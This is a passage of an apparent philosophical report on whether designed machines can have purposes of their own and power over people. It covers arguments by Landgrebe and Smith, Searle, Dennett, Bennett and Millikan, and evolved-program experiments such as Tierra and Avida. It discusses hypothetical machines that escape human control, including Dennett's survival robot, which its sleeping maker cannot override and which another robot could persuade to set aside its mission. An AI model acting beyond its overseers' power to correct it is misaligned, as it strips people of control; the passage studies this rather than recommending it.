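But the argument needs more than the fact that nobody can deduce the coconut use from the paperweight use, because the robot could work it out from the block's hardness and shape and some general knowledge of what happens when a brittle thing hits a hard edge. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the use this way, but reply that the use was then already implicit in what the program had been given. By that standard, an engineer who works out a new use from the laws of mechanics has not discovered anything either.

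A system does not need a complete list of uses to find one of them. In Turing's number puzzle, the person searching could test possible answers without already knowing the right one. Language models can now suggest odd uses for an engine block, probably including some that their developers never thought of. Roli and colleagues would presumably say that a model is recombining what people have written. They may be right, but if that rules out these suggestions, it is hard to think of anything a program could do that would count against their view.

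They partly acknowledge this problem, admitting that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that their account explains more, because it covers self-repair as well as goal-seeking. That is a good reason for a biologist to prefer it, but it does not help predict what a machine will do.

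### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith address power directly. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) argues that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, so nobody need fear that such machines will take over. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in steps, which come to this:

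1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and anything beyond it is too.

"Complex" is a technical term here, and Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features of a complex system. It gains and loses parts over time. Its parts play different roles, and the roles can change. All four basic physical forces act in it. Averages over its possible states do not predict where it will go. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts. Finally, it is chaotic, so tiny initial differences can become large. For example, an error of one millimetre that doubles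 every day grows to more than 1,000 kilometres in 30 days.

All three critics accept that such systems are hard to model. Rapaport, a computer scientist who worked at the same university as Smith, objects that this does not make modelling them impossible. Landgrebe and Smith's example of a mathematical impossibility is Turing's proof that no general method can determine which programs stop, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. He thinks they show only that nobody *now* knows how to model the brain completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply in the book that the missing mathematics would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined calculus either.

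He also questions whether anyone needs a complete model. Every model leaves things out, including the ones people carry in their heads, yet people still cope with the world. Simon, a philosopher, argues that if people cope with hurricanes and stock markets using rough and often mistaken models, rough models must be enough for a machine too. If rough models are not enough, then people do not cope either, and a machine's failure to cope is no objection to it.

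Simon also distinguishes predicting exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore from simulating a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Landgrebe and Smith's argument may show that nobody could make an exact digital copy of a particular person. But to build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would need only a system of the right general kind, and it might not have to be as complex as a brain.

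The most damaging reply for the wider question comes from Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a largely admiring review of the book of the same title. He points out that people can build things they cannot model. A programmer can write a program that runs on an ordinary computer and rewrites itself as it runs, even though no general method can predict what it will do. Similarly, smiths made good steel for centuries before anyone could explain why carbon hardens iron.

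Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore assumes that whoever makes a mind must first have an adequate theory of it. Natural selection produced brains without a theory of anything, as Beverley complained in 1867. If engineers can set up a process, test what it produces and keep what works, the brain's complexity does not prevent them from making a mind, though it may prevent them from understanding it. Simon adds that neural network training already has several of the seven features, such as parts that change over time and behaviour close to chaos. He also mentions neural organoids, programmable clumps of living nerve cells, which would have the required complexity even if nothing in a computer does.

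### Conversation and driving

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation as a whole. In November 2022, a few months after their book came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the following July, Rapaport thought it arguably did respond this way, though he agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that it did not understand its output. Later models are much better at long conversations. They still make mistakes, but if "any given conversation" is read to allow none, no human speaker would pass either.

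The result matters because Landgrebe and Smith called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level machine intelligence. It seriously undermines their main conclusion if fluent and relevant conversation counts as mastery. If mastery also requires understanding, the conclusion could still be true, but it would no longer predict much about what machines will be able to do.

They held that people need self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that such proof is unavailable for complex systems. Saba gives a further reason from the book, that self-driving cars would change the traffic they had learned from, so no amount of training data would be enough. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its own researchers have reported fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places, though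 their analysis covers only areas the company chose to serve. This is evidence against the claim that training could never be enough, but not against the claim about proof, because nobody has proved that the cars are safe. Rapaport had already questioned why anyone should demand proof, since human drivers offer none, and proposed comparing the number of serious accidents instead.

Landgrebe and Smith also maintain that machines have no will, so a machine could not set out to rule anyone. This claim does not depend on the mathematics of complex systems, and it could be true even if machines matched people at every task.

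### Which artefacts these theories exclude

The 2009 definition does not exclude artefacts. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they wanted their definition to help people build artificial agents. Tomczyk also allows for an artificial agent, and expects that it would work like a living organism without being biologically alive. These writers think that present machines fall short of agency because of how they are organised, and that engineers could change this.

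Roli and colleagues go further and exclude anything that only runs an algorithm, including a robot controlled by one. They make an exception for machines that people might build from living cells. Such a machine could choose its own goals, and they are apprehensive about it because it would not share human interests "by definition" and might be beyond human control. The claim about interests is too strong, since two people can each choose their own goals and still want the same thing. But like Marks on the artificial brain, Roli and colleagues do not think having a designer would make such a machine safe.

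Landgrebe and Smith come closest to excluding every artefact, because they think nobody can engineer a system as complex as an organism. But their argument is about what people can design from a model, and has little bearing on what people could breed, grow or train.

Tomczyk argues that a person working closely with a computer can form a single agent with it, and that some groups can be agents too, because their members create and enforce the norms the group lives by. John Mingers, a critic of such views, objects that a group does not produce its members as a cell produces its membrane. If Tomczyk is right, a company in which software makes most of the decisions and the staff carry them out might be an agent, with the living staff supplying the self-maintenance. The software would not be an agent by itself, but each member of staff might still be unable to change what the company did.

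### Power without self-maintenance

Even combined with Pettit's account of domination, these theories do not show that present machines cannot dominate anyone. Pettit says that only agents dominate, and the 2009 definition implies that present machines are not agents, but "agent" means something different in each. A system that produces none of its own parts could still interfere at will in Pettit's sense, selecting its interference to suit a goal and changing tactics when people resisted.

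Roli and colleagues accept that algorithms may produce "powerful AI systems" with impressive and fairly general abilities. They deny only that these would be true general intelligence. Rapaport writes that a machine that failed to understand a pun, or responded badly in an emergency, might still "rule the world".

Self-maintenance affects power because people may be able to refuse to repair a machine that cannot repair itself. Whether their refusal would work does not depend on whether the machine counts as an agent. A bacterium meets all three conditions for agency but has no power over the person who grows it in a dish.

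## Whether a machine's purposes are only its designer's, since 1980

Theorists of self-maintenance think a machine's purposes belong to someone else because the machine has no needs. Since 1980, other philosophers have defended a similar conclusion by asking what gives anything in a machine its meaning.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define the technical term "intentionality" as aboutness. Beliefs have it because they can be about things such as icebergs, which are not themselves about anything. Intending to do something is only one example. Wanting is another, and someone can want a two-ton diamond even if none has ever existed. Purposes are likewise about results that may never happen. So if everything in a machine gets its aboutness from people, the machine's purposes come from people too.

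Many philosophers distinguish original intentionality from derived intentionality, which a thing has only because some other mind gave it. A printed sentence is about Napoleon only because people who have heard of him use those marks to talk about him. On this view, the people's thoughts have original intentionality because they do not get their meaning from anything else.

John Haugeland's example is an encyclopaedia, which contains information only because people made it to use. If the text were put into a computer that answered typed questions, a naive user might think she was talking to somebody, but the computer would still be a reference book with a better index. A chess computer has something more like a goal, since it tries to win, yet it seems natural to say that this goal also derives from the people who wanted an opponent. Many people have concluded from such examples that no artefact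 could ever have original intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". That seems right, because each artefact in the series can do a little more than the last, and the examples don't show that a later one could not do enough to have original intentionality.

### Searle on programs and artefacts

The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though the story did not say so.

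Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols people pass in. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape. He does not know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that his replies are answers. Eventually he answers as well as a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

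Some researchers at Berkeley replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scrap paper, understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and there would still be no understanding of Chinese anywhere. Others at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle said that if he were inside the robot, some of the symbols might come from the camera and others might move the arms, but he wouldn't know it. The first reply still has many supporters, who think a man who has memorised the rules could be carrying out a process that understands things he does not.

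Searle concluded that computers only seem to have intentionality, and that any meaning people find in them belongs to their programmers and users. This makes a computer's purposes dependent on people. But he thought a man-made machine could obviously think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like a human one, so his reason was not that computers have makers. "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects," he wrote. He allowed that other materials might work too, since Martians might think with a different chemistry. He said only evidence could settle this, just as only evidence could settle whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

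Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, again distinguished whether a machine can think from whether it could think just by running a program. In his view, if engineers designed and built an artificial brain that could think, its thoughts would still be its own. His objection is to one way of making a mind, so it does not support the general claim that a designed thing has no purposes of its own.

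The Chinese room also offers little reassurance about machines gaining power over people, because its answers are as good as a native speaker's. A general who followed the room's advice would win or lose just as he would if a Chinese adviser had given him the same advice. Searle later argued that computers have no motives for taking over, but the thought experiment does not establish this.

### A vending machine in Panama

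Daniel Dennett thought Searle and his allies were mistaken more about people than about machines. He explained why in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", an essay he circulated in 1986 and published in 1987. It begins with a soft-drink machine built in the United States. A quarter puts the machine into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight can also put the machine into Q.

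People then say the machine has made a mistake, but the same laws of physics explain its responses to the disc and the quarter. Its response to the disc counts as a mistake only because its builders and users want quarters. When Dennett raised such examples in a discussion, the philosopher Jerry Fodor told him they were irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality.

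Dennett then moves the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984 American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not distinguish them. In Panama the same coins put the machine into the same state as before, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and an American quarter is as much a fake as the metal disc. The meaning of the machine's state has changed without any change inside the machine.

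Dennett also argues that the machine's first acceptance of a balboa is already correct if the holder of the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect balboas. If someone shipped the machine to Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning when people begin to rely on them.

Searle could agree with all of this, because he had said that a computer's meaning comes from its users as well as its programmers. It is harder to accept for anyone who thinks a machine's purposes are its designer's. The engineer who built the vending machine wanted it to accept American quarters, but her wishes don't determine its purpose in Panama. Aristotle's helmsman and the users of Bell's telephone raised a similar difficulty. A defender of dependence of purpose would do better to say that a simple machine's purposes come from whoever is using it now,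 but this gives its designer no special authority over it.

### The robot and the sleeper

In Dennett's second, much more complicated example, a man wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years. His grandchildren will be long dead by then, and he cannot rely on later descendants to care about him. He could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but it could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So he puts it inside a giant mobile robot.

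The man will be asleep, so he cannot steer. The robot has to find its own fuel, recognise dangers and make new plans when things change. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with other robots for energy and lubricants, and decide when an alliance is worth the risk. Dennett thinks it would need to monitor its own states and could report on them, so it would have something like opinions about what it was doing. Its ultimate goal is to keep the sleeper alive, but it derives subsidiary goals from that one, and some of them may take a century to pursue.

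Arthur Samuel had said much the same in 1960, when he told Wiener that a machine has only the intentions its programmer specified and others derived from them. Every goal of Dennett's robot could trace back to the sleeping man it was built to protect, and the robot could still end up harming him or destroying itself. Some of its projects may be badly judged, and another robot may persuade it to put that robot's mission ahead of its own.

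Dennett wrote the story to make a point about meaning, but the robot also has power over its maker, because it decides where he goes and whether he survives, and he can't take that power back before 2401. He chose this arrangement, and it may turn out well, but if it turns out badly, having given the robot its purposes will not help him. His situation is an extreme case of what Wiener warned about, where people cannot interfere with a machine in time.

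Anyone who agrees with Searle and Fodor about artefacts has to say that the robot only behaves *as if* it were planning and deciding. Dennett replies by comparing people with the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for genes. Genes cannot react quickly to events, so natural selection has given some bodies brains that can plan for themselves, just as the sleeper gave his robot a control system. The body's plans may then conflict with the spread of its genes, as they do when a couple decides not to have children. The argument goes roughly like this:

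1. The robot's purposes are derived because a design process produced it for the benefit of something else.
2. A design process also produced human beings for the benefit of something else, namely their genes.
3. So human purposes are derived in the same way.

*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) quotes a passage in which Dennett says that human purposes are real but derived, and that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. If Dennett is right, nobody can dismiss a machine's purposes merely because they are derived, since the same argument would dismiss human purposes.

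Nothing inside the vending machine determined whether Q meant a quarter or a balboa. If people are like that, as the argument implies, a person has no special authority about what her own thoughts mean, and where two interpretations fit equally well, neither is the right one. This is much easier to believe about a frog than about oneself. Dennett discusses a frog that catches and swallows a lead pellet. The signal from its eye might mean "fly", in which case it was wrong, or "small dark moving thing", in which case it was right. He thinks the only way to choose is to ask what the frog's eye is good for, and that this will not always give a single answer.

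### Whether selection has any purposes to pass on

The comparison between selection and the sleeper has a weakness. The sleeper builds the robot because he wants to survive, but neither natural selection nor genes want anything. If "derived" means passed on by a mind that already had some purpose, then human purposes cannot derive from selection.

Dennett raised this difficulty himself, asking how something literal could depend on something metaphorical. He answered that selection can favour a trait for one reason rather than another without representing either reason. Hearts make a noise as well as pumping blood, but they spread because they pump. He also thought it was an advantage of his account that selection has no mind. If every purpose came from an earlier mind with purposes of its own, the series would never end, so the first source must be mindless.

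This is a plausible account of how purposes began. But "derived" means something different in step 3 of the argument than in step 1. The robot got its purposes from someone who had them, while people got theirs through a process that had none. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, agreed that selection has no foresight but said that it differs from engineers only in degree. Some engineers are dull and adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and even a brilliant one may miss the right design. That is true of skill, but even a dull engineer wants something from the machine she is building.

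So a defender of the argument from dependence can rightly say that the robot is supposed to serve somebody and a person is not, at least if no god made her. But this difference does not show that the robot has no aims of its own, since parents who want an heir also have plans for their child, and the child still has aims.

Fodor objected more broadly. According to Dennett's reply, *Granny versus mother nature*, Fodor claimed that nobody could base a theory of intentionality on evolution, because there is no representation in natural selection. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996), Fodor argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from what evolutionary adaptation provides. He later attacked the theory of natural selection itself. Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, summarises him as saying that only minds can select, so Darwin's comparison with animal breeders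 was misleading.

Fodor's later claim seems too strong. Every heart that pumps also makes a noise, but an animal could live with a silent heart that pumped and would die with a noisy one that didn't. Selection therefore favoured pumping in a clear sense, though nobody had pumping in mind. Fodor's earlier objection is harder to answer, because a heart has a function without being *about* anything. Dennett replied that meaning can develop from the meaningless by small steps, as living things developed from lifeless ones. He may well be right, but this doesn't determine which things have developed far enough to have meaning, and it gives no reason why a machine could not develop it in the same way.

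Searle rejects the comparison differently. In 1980 he insisted that the difference between things with minds and things without them must lie in the things themselves. Otherwise, he said, anyone could choose to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none. On his view, evolution explains how people came to have brains, but meaning comes from what brains do now, and their history does not matter to it. This lets him escape Dennett's conclusion, but it commits him to saying that a machine's origin does not matter either.

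Nanay argues that selection does not explain human purposes in the way a programmer explains a computer's. He begins with a dispute among philosophers of biology. Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates things. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only the one with a useful new trait survives. Her own offspring inherits the trait, and would have inherited it even if her brother had lived. Karen Neander replied that cumulative selection does help to explain traits. She is surely right about an organ such as the eye, because selection determines which animals are around for the next mutation to improve.

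Nanay has a second objection, which would apply even if Neander is right. A designer who intends a corkscrew to open bottles has settled what that corkscrew is for. But selection acted on other hearts, the ones that belonged to a person's ancestors, so it can settle what her heart is for only if hers is the same kind of thing. Nanay considers three ways of deciding this, and thinks that they all fail:

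- **By function.** This is circular, because function is what selection was supposed to explain.
- **By shape.** Fish and crocodiles have differently built hearts, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- **By descent.** This would put an eagle's wing in the same category as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. Counting only recent ancestors does not help, in his view, because what counts as recent depends on when the function changed.

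The third option may be better than Nanay allows. One can ask what the forelimbs of an eagle's nearest ancestors did that helped those birds to breed, without first deciding whether to call them wings. And even if Nanay is right, only Dennett's reply to Searle fails. Nanay says that computers might still think, and that the more usual reply, that a computer's intentionality is not derived at all, was becoming more promising as programs acquired impressive abilities that nobody had built into them.

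In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) said he had been "dumfounded" that philosophers simply dismissed the idea of people as survival machines, even though the biology behind it was not controversial. He blamed a naive hostility to Darwin in the humanities and said he was writing a book to correct it. This diagnosis fits Fodor's later work fairly well but is less fair to other critics, who can accept that selection built bodies that tend to spread their genes and still ask why a thought about Paris should get its meaning from that.

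### Reading goals from behaviour

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of Dennett's work but thought Dennett did not need evolution here. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that people explained behaviour by beliefs and wants for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection. He says a pattern in the behaviour justifies such an explanation. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, one mechanism covers every case, and there is no reason to talk about what the creature wants. But suppose an animal gets food by running, swimming or climbing, depending on the situation, and is guided sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. No single mechanism covers all these cases, but in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. Bennett's unity condition requires that an explanation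 by beliefs and wants unite cases in this way.

The same approach can identify mistakes. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of windblown bark. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, there is good reason to say that it mistook the bark for a fly, even if nobody knows how the animal evolved.

By this standard the vending machine has no goals, because it does nothing to get people to put coins in. Bennett says this is because its behaviour is so simple, not because it is an artefact. He also notices a flaw in the comparison between its owners and natural selection. The owners' wishes can change during the machine's life, but what selection favoured is a fact about an animal's origins, and moving the animal to Panama can't change it. Dennett replied that he had deliberately picked something so simple that nobody would argue about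 what its states really mean. He challenged his critics to say what makes a real answer possible in more complicated cases.

The survival robot would presumably meet Bennett's condition, since it has many different ways of finding fuel and avoiding danger. Someone who watched it long enough could work out what it was trying to do without knowing who built it. Bennett's condition is also close to this report's working definition of an agent. If the robot can get fuel in twenty ways, people will not stop it by blocking one of them.

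Bennett still gives history a role. If an animal has found food in five different ways, that might be a coincidence, with no reason to expect it to find a sixth. It is not a coincidence if selection kept those mechanisms because they got food, or if the animal learns from its successes. Bennett therefore thinks that beliefs and wants need a history of evolution or of learning, but not necessarily both. He sets aside special creation, but remarks that one form of it would also be enough. If so, the fact that an engineer built the robot to find fuel is a good reason to expect it to go on finding fuel. This nearly reverses the argument from dependence, because having a designer becomes a reason to take a machine's goals seriously.

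The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had once written that thermostats have beliefs, thought Dennett's example exaggerated how uncertain such interpretations are. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compared interpreting a machine to solving a coded message. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet into a simple substitution code, but a message of about thirty letters usually has only one sensible solution. He expected a reasonably elaborate robot to have only one sensible interpretation as well.

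That is probably right if the robot has behaved in many different ways in many situations. But two goals can produce the same behaviour until a situation arises in which they require different actions. A robot that protects the sleeper and a robot that protects the capsule might act identically for three hundred years, until the sleeper dies and only the second robot keeps protecting the capsule.

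### Functions that depend on history

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, gives history a much larger role than Bennett does. On the theory she published in 1984, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals with hearts produce offspring that also had them. The theory explains how something can fail at what it is for. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, and most sperm never fertilise an egg, though that is what they are for. Millikan gives a similar account of signals. The signal from a frog's eye is about food because snapping in response to such signals fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them.

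Artefacts can have functions of this kind too. Manufacturers keep copying screwdrivers, for example, because earlier ones turned screws. A completely new invention has no ancestors, so Millikan says its function comes from its inventor's intention. A machine's purpose can therefore depend on its designer, but perhaps only at the start. Suppose someone builds the first of Alfred Marshall's self-copying machines to polish brass, and after many generations the machines survive by finding coal. On Millikan's view, the later machines are for finding coal, whatever their builder intended.

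In 1987, Donald Davidson described a difficult case for theories like this. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy.

Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts. Swampman cannot *recognise* anyone, because he has never met anyone, and he cannot mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he did not learn the word from houses. Millikan had imagined a similar accidental duplicate in her 1984 book and had also denied that it would have beliefs, but her reason was that none of its parts has a history of selection, so on her theory even its heart has no function.

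Many people find this very hard to accept. Swampman will step out of the way of a bus and look for milk in the fridge. Assuming that he has Davidson's beliefs will predict his behaviour as accurately as it did Davidson's. Searle's 1980 view implies that Swampman does think, since his brain can do everything Davidson's could.

Millikan replies that an imaginary case does not refute her, because she is explaining what functions are in the real world, much as chemists explained what water is. McCarthy gives this some support in his letter, where he says that objects produced by neither design nor selection almost never have an interesting interpretation of this sort. Her reply is reasonable for someone who studies actual animals, but it is less satisfactory here, because the question is whether a thing *must* have a certain kind of history to have purposes, and an extremely unlikely example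 can be relevant to that.

Millikan's theory supports the claim that a machine can have its own purposes because selection or training gave them to it. But the theory makes a system's origin decisive, so someone who thinks origin is irrelevant can't rely on it. Someone who shares the common reaction to Swampman has a good reason to think origin is irrelevant, but then she can't say that training makes a machine's purposes its own. She has to argue from what the machine does now, as Bennett mostly does.

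The other side should not take much comfort from this. If Millikan is right, the history that matters is a record of copying and success, which does not require a conscious designer. If Davidson is right, it is past contact with people and things, which a machine could have. Fred Dretske, who agreed with Searle about the computers of the 1980s, thought that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was new but could acquire it by learning. Fodor asked in reply whether a whistle blows when the learning period ends and the meanings become fixed. The same question arises for Swampman, who starts meeting Davidson's friends as soon as he leaves the swamp. At some point he will have known them long enough to recognise them, but the way he treats them need not change then.

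Lightning might also make a duplicate of the survival robot, with an empty capsule inside. On Millikan's view, the duplicate would have no purpose. It would still defend its capsule and compete for fuel exactly as the first robot did, so anyone who wanted the same fuel would find it just as hard to deal with.

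## Artefacts produced by blind search, since 1990

If selection or training can give a machine purposes, as Millikan's theory allows, it matters what they produce in practice. Marshall's coal-finding machines and Ashby's chess player were imaginary, but since about 1990 researchers have built systems of roughly that kind and reported the results.

The four experiments below use blind search, which means making variations of a design and keeping some of them according to a score, with no foresight of the result. In two of them nobody wrote a score, and a program did well only in the sense that more copies of it survived. All four had conscious makers, so they test step 1 of the argument from dependence by showing how much the makers decided and how much they left open.

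### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held short programs that copied themselves. Thomas Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program, an 80-instruction "ancestor", by hand. It found its own beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, reserved that much memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and set the copy running.

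The memory in Ray's system held 60,000 instructions. When it was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors. The system also flipped bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray did not score the programs. Those that copied themselves quickly and avoided errors left more copies.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit produced a program with no copying routine. Tierra's programs locate parts of their code by short patterns instead of numbered positions. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so flipping one bit turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this error stops measuring itself at the copying routine, calculates its length as 45, and copies only those 45 instructions to its offspring.

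The short offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run one another's code and only stops them from overwriting it. When the short program calls for the pattern 1100, the system searches nearby memory, finds the pattern in a full-length neighbour, and runs the neighbour's copying routine on the short program. The short program is now a parasite, with an advantage over its host because it has less to copy.

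Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted them. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control. It replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded.

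Ray had not written any of these, but he had written the rule that lets one program run another's code, and he knew that such rules would determine which relationships were possible. Marks could fairly say that parasites fell within a range Ray had built in, though Ray still had to discover them by watching.

Thomas Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because he feared that programs evolving in a real machine's code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Inside the simulation, he wrote, they were "nothing more than data". They had no power over him because he had deliberately confined them. If he had let them out, the fact that he wrote their ancestor would not have protected anyone.

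### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used blind search to design hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), a paper from a 1996 conference, describes his experiment on a chip that software can rewire internally. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

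This would have been easy with a clock to time the tones, but he did not provide one. Each of the 100 cells he used on the chip reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the faster tone repeats only once every ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The search went like this:

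1. A computer generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output differed between the two tones.
3. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and mutating the others, with high scorers more likely to be parents.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

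The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the tone. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones cleanly. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. In that time the computer carried out about 250,000 tests, while the number of possible strings has 542 digits.

Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed these unconnected cells at a constant value. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling with nearby cells. When he and a colleague later examined the circuit, they found that it stopped changing whenever the input was high. Within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, however, the circuit responded according to how long the high period had lasted. They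 could explain how the rest of the circuit used this information, but not how the chip stored it.

In *Creatures from primordial silicone*, the journalist Clive Davidson describes another of Thompson's circuits, which tells the spoken word "go" from "stop". He writes that Thompson cannot ask the designer how it works "because there wasn't one". This is true of the wiring but overstated for the circuit as a whole, because Thompson chose the task and worked hard on the formula for scoring circuits. Early attempts failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so partial progress earned no credit. Another version rewarded useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output, and the search got stuck on them until he adjusted the formula.

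The circuit also depended heavily on its surroundings. It worked within the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved but became unreliable outside it. When Thompson loaded the best design into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. People may therefore have to do more to maintain a design that nobody planned than an ordinary one, even though they do not fully understand it.

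### A complex function in Avida

Avida resembles Tierra, but its programs can earn extra running time by performing logic operations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether a complex ability could evolve from simpler ones. The ability was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ.

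The programs had only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Performing EQU takes at least five nand instructions, correctly coordinated with other instructions. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic functions. Performing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's speed. Harder functions multiplied its speed by 4, 8 or 16, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It did not evolve in any of another 50 populations where only EQU was rewarded, though these populations tried more variants on average.

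The simpler functions were essential as a group, but no particular one was. Lenski and colleagues ran 360 more populations without rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU still evolved in 124 of these populations (34%).

In one successful population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the task, yet it differed by a single mutation from a parent that could not perform EQU. The previous mutation had cut the parent's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, the offspring could no longer perform EQU. Its ability therefore depended on a change that would have looked like a mistake to anyone checking each change as it came.

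### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that somebody had written to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" that started instead with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions in a very simple programming language, and the rest did nothing or served as data. The instructions could move two pointers, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, and copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's.

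The computer did not score or reward the programs. In each round, it paired them at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result, and separated the halves again. Running a pair could rewrite either half because the programs and their data shared the same bytes.

For a long time little seems to happen. Then in some runs a program appears that copies itself over whatever it is paired with, and soon its copies fill most of the soup. Such a takeover happened within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers planted one self-copier by hand, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Without planting, a takeover happened that early in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the takeovers were not simply due to self-copiers present from the start.

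Self-copying programs took over about as often with random mutation switched off as with it on. The researchers concluded that such programs arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another, and only secondarily because of random changes.

Members of the same Google team later revised this. The first study could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could pick out a single one. They counted how many programs each method had to check, on average, before it found the first:

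- Letting programs run on one another took about 5 million.
- Generating programs at random, with every byte equally likely, took 29 million.
- Generating them at random but making about half the bytes instructions took 450,000.
- Also favouring the byte 64, which helps to place the two pointers exactly one program apart, took 94,000.

Random generation finds self-copiers faster than interaction does if someone adjusts the odds sensibly. By these counts, the last method is about 53 times as fast as interaction. Knierim and colleagues give the figure as 25, apparently because they counted interactions, each of which changes two programs. Self-copiers still need interaction to spread, because without it they have nothing to copy themselves onto.

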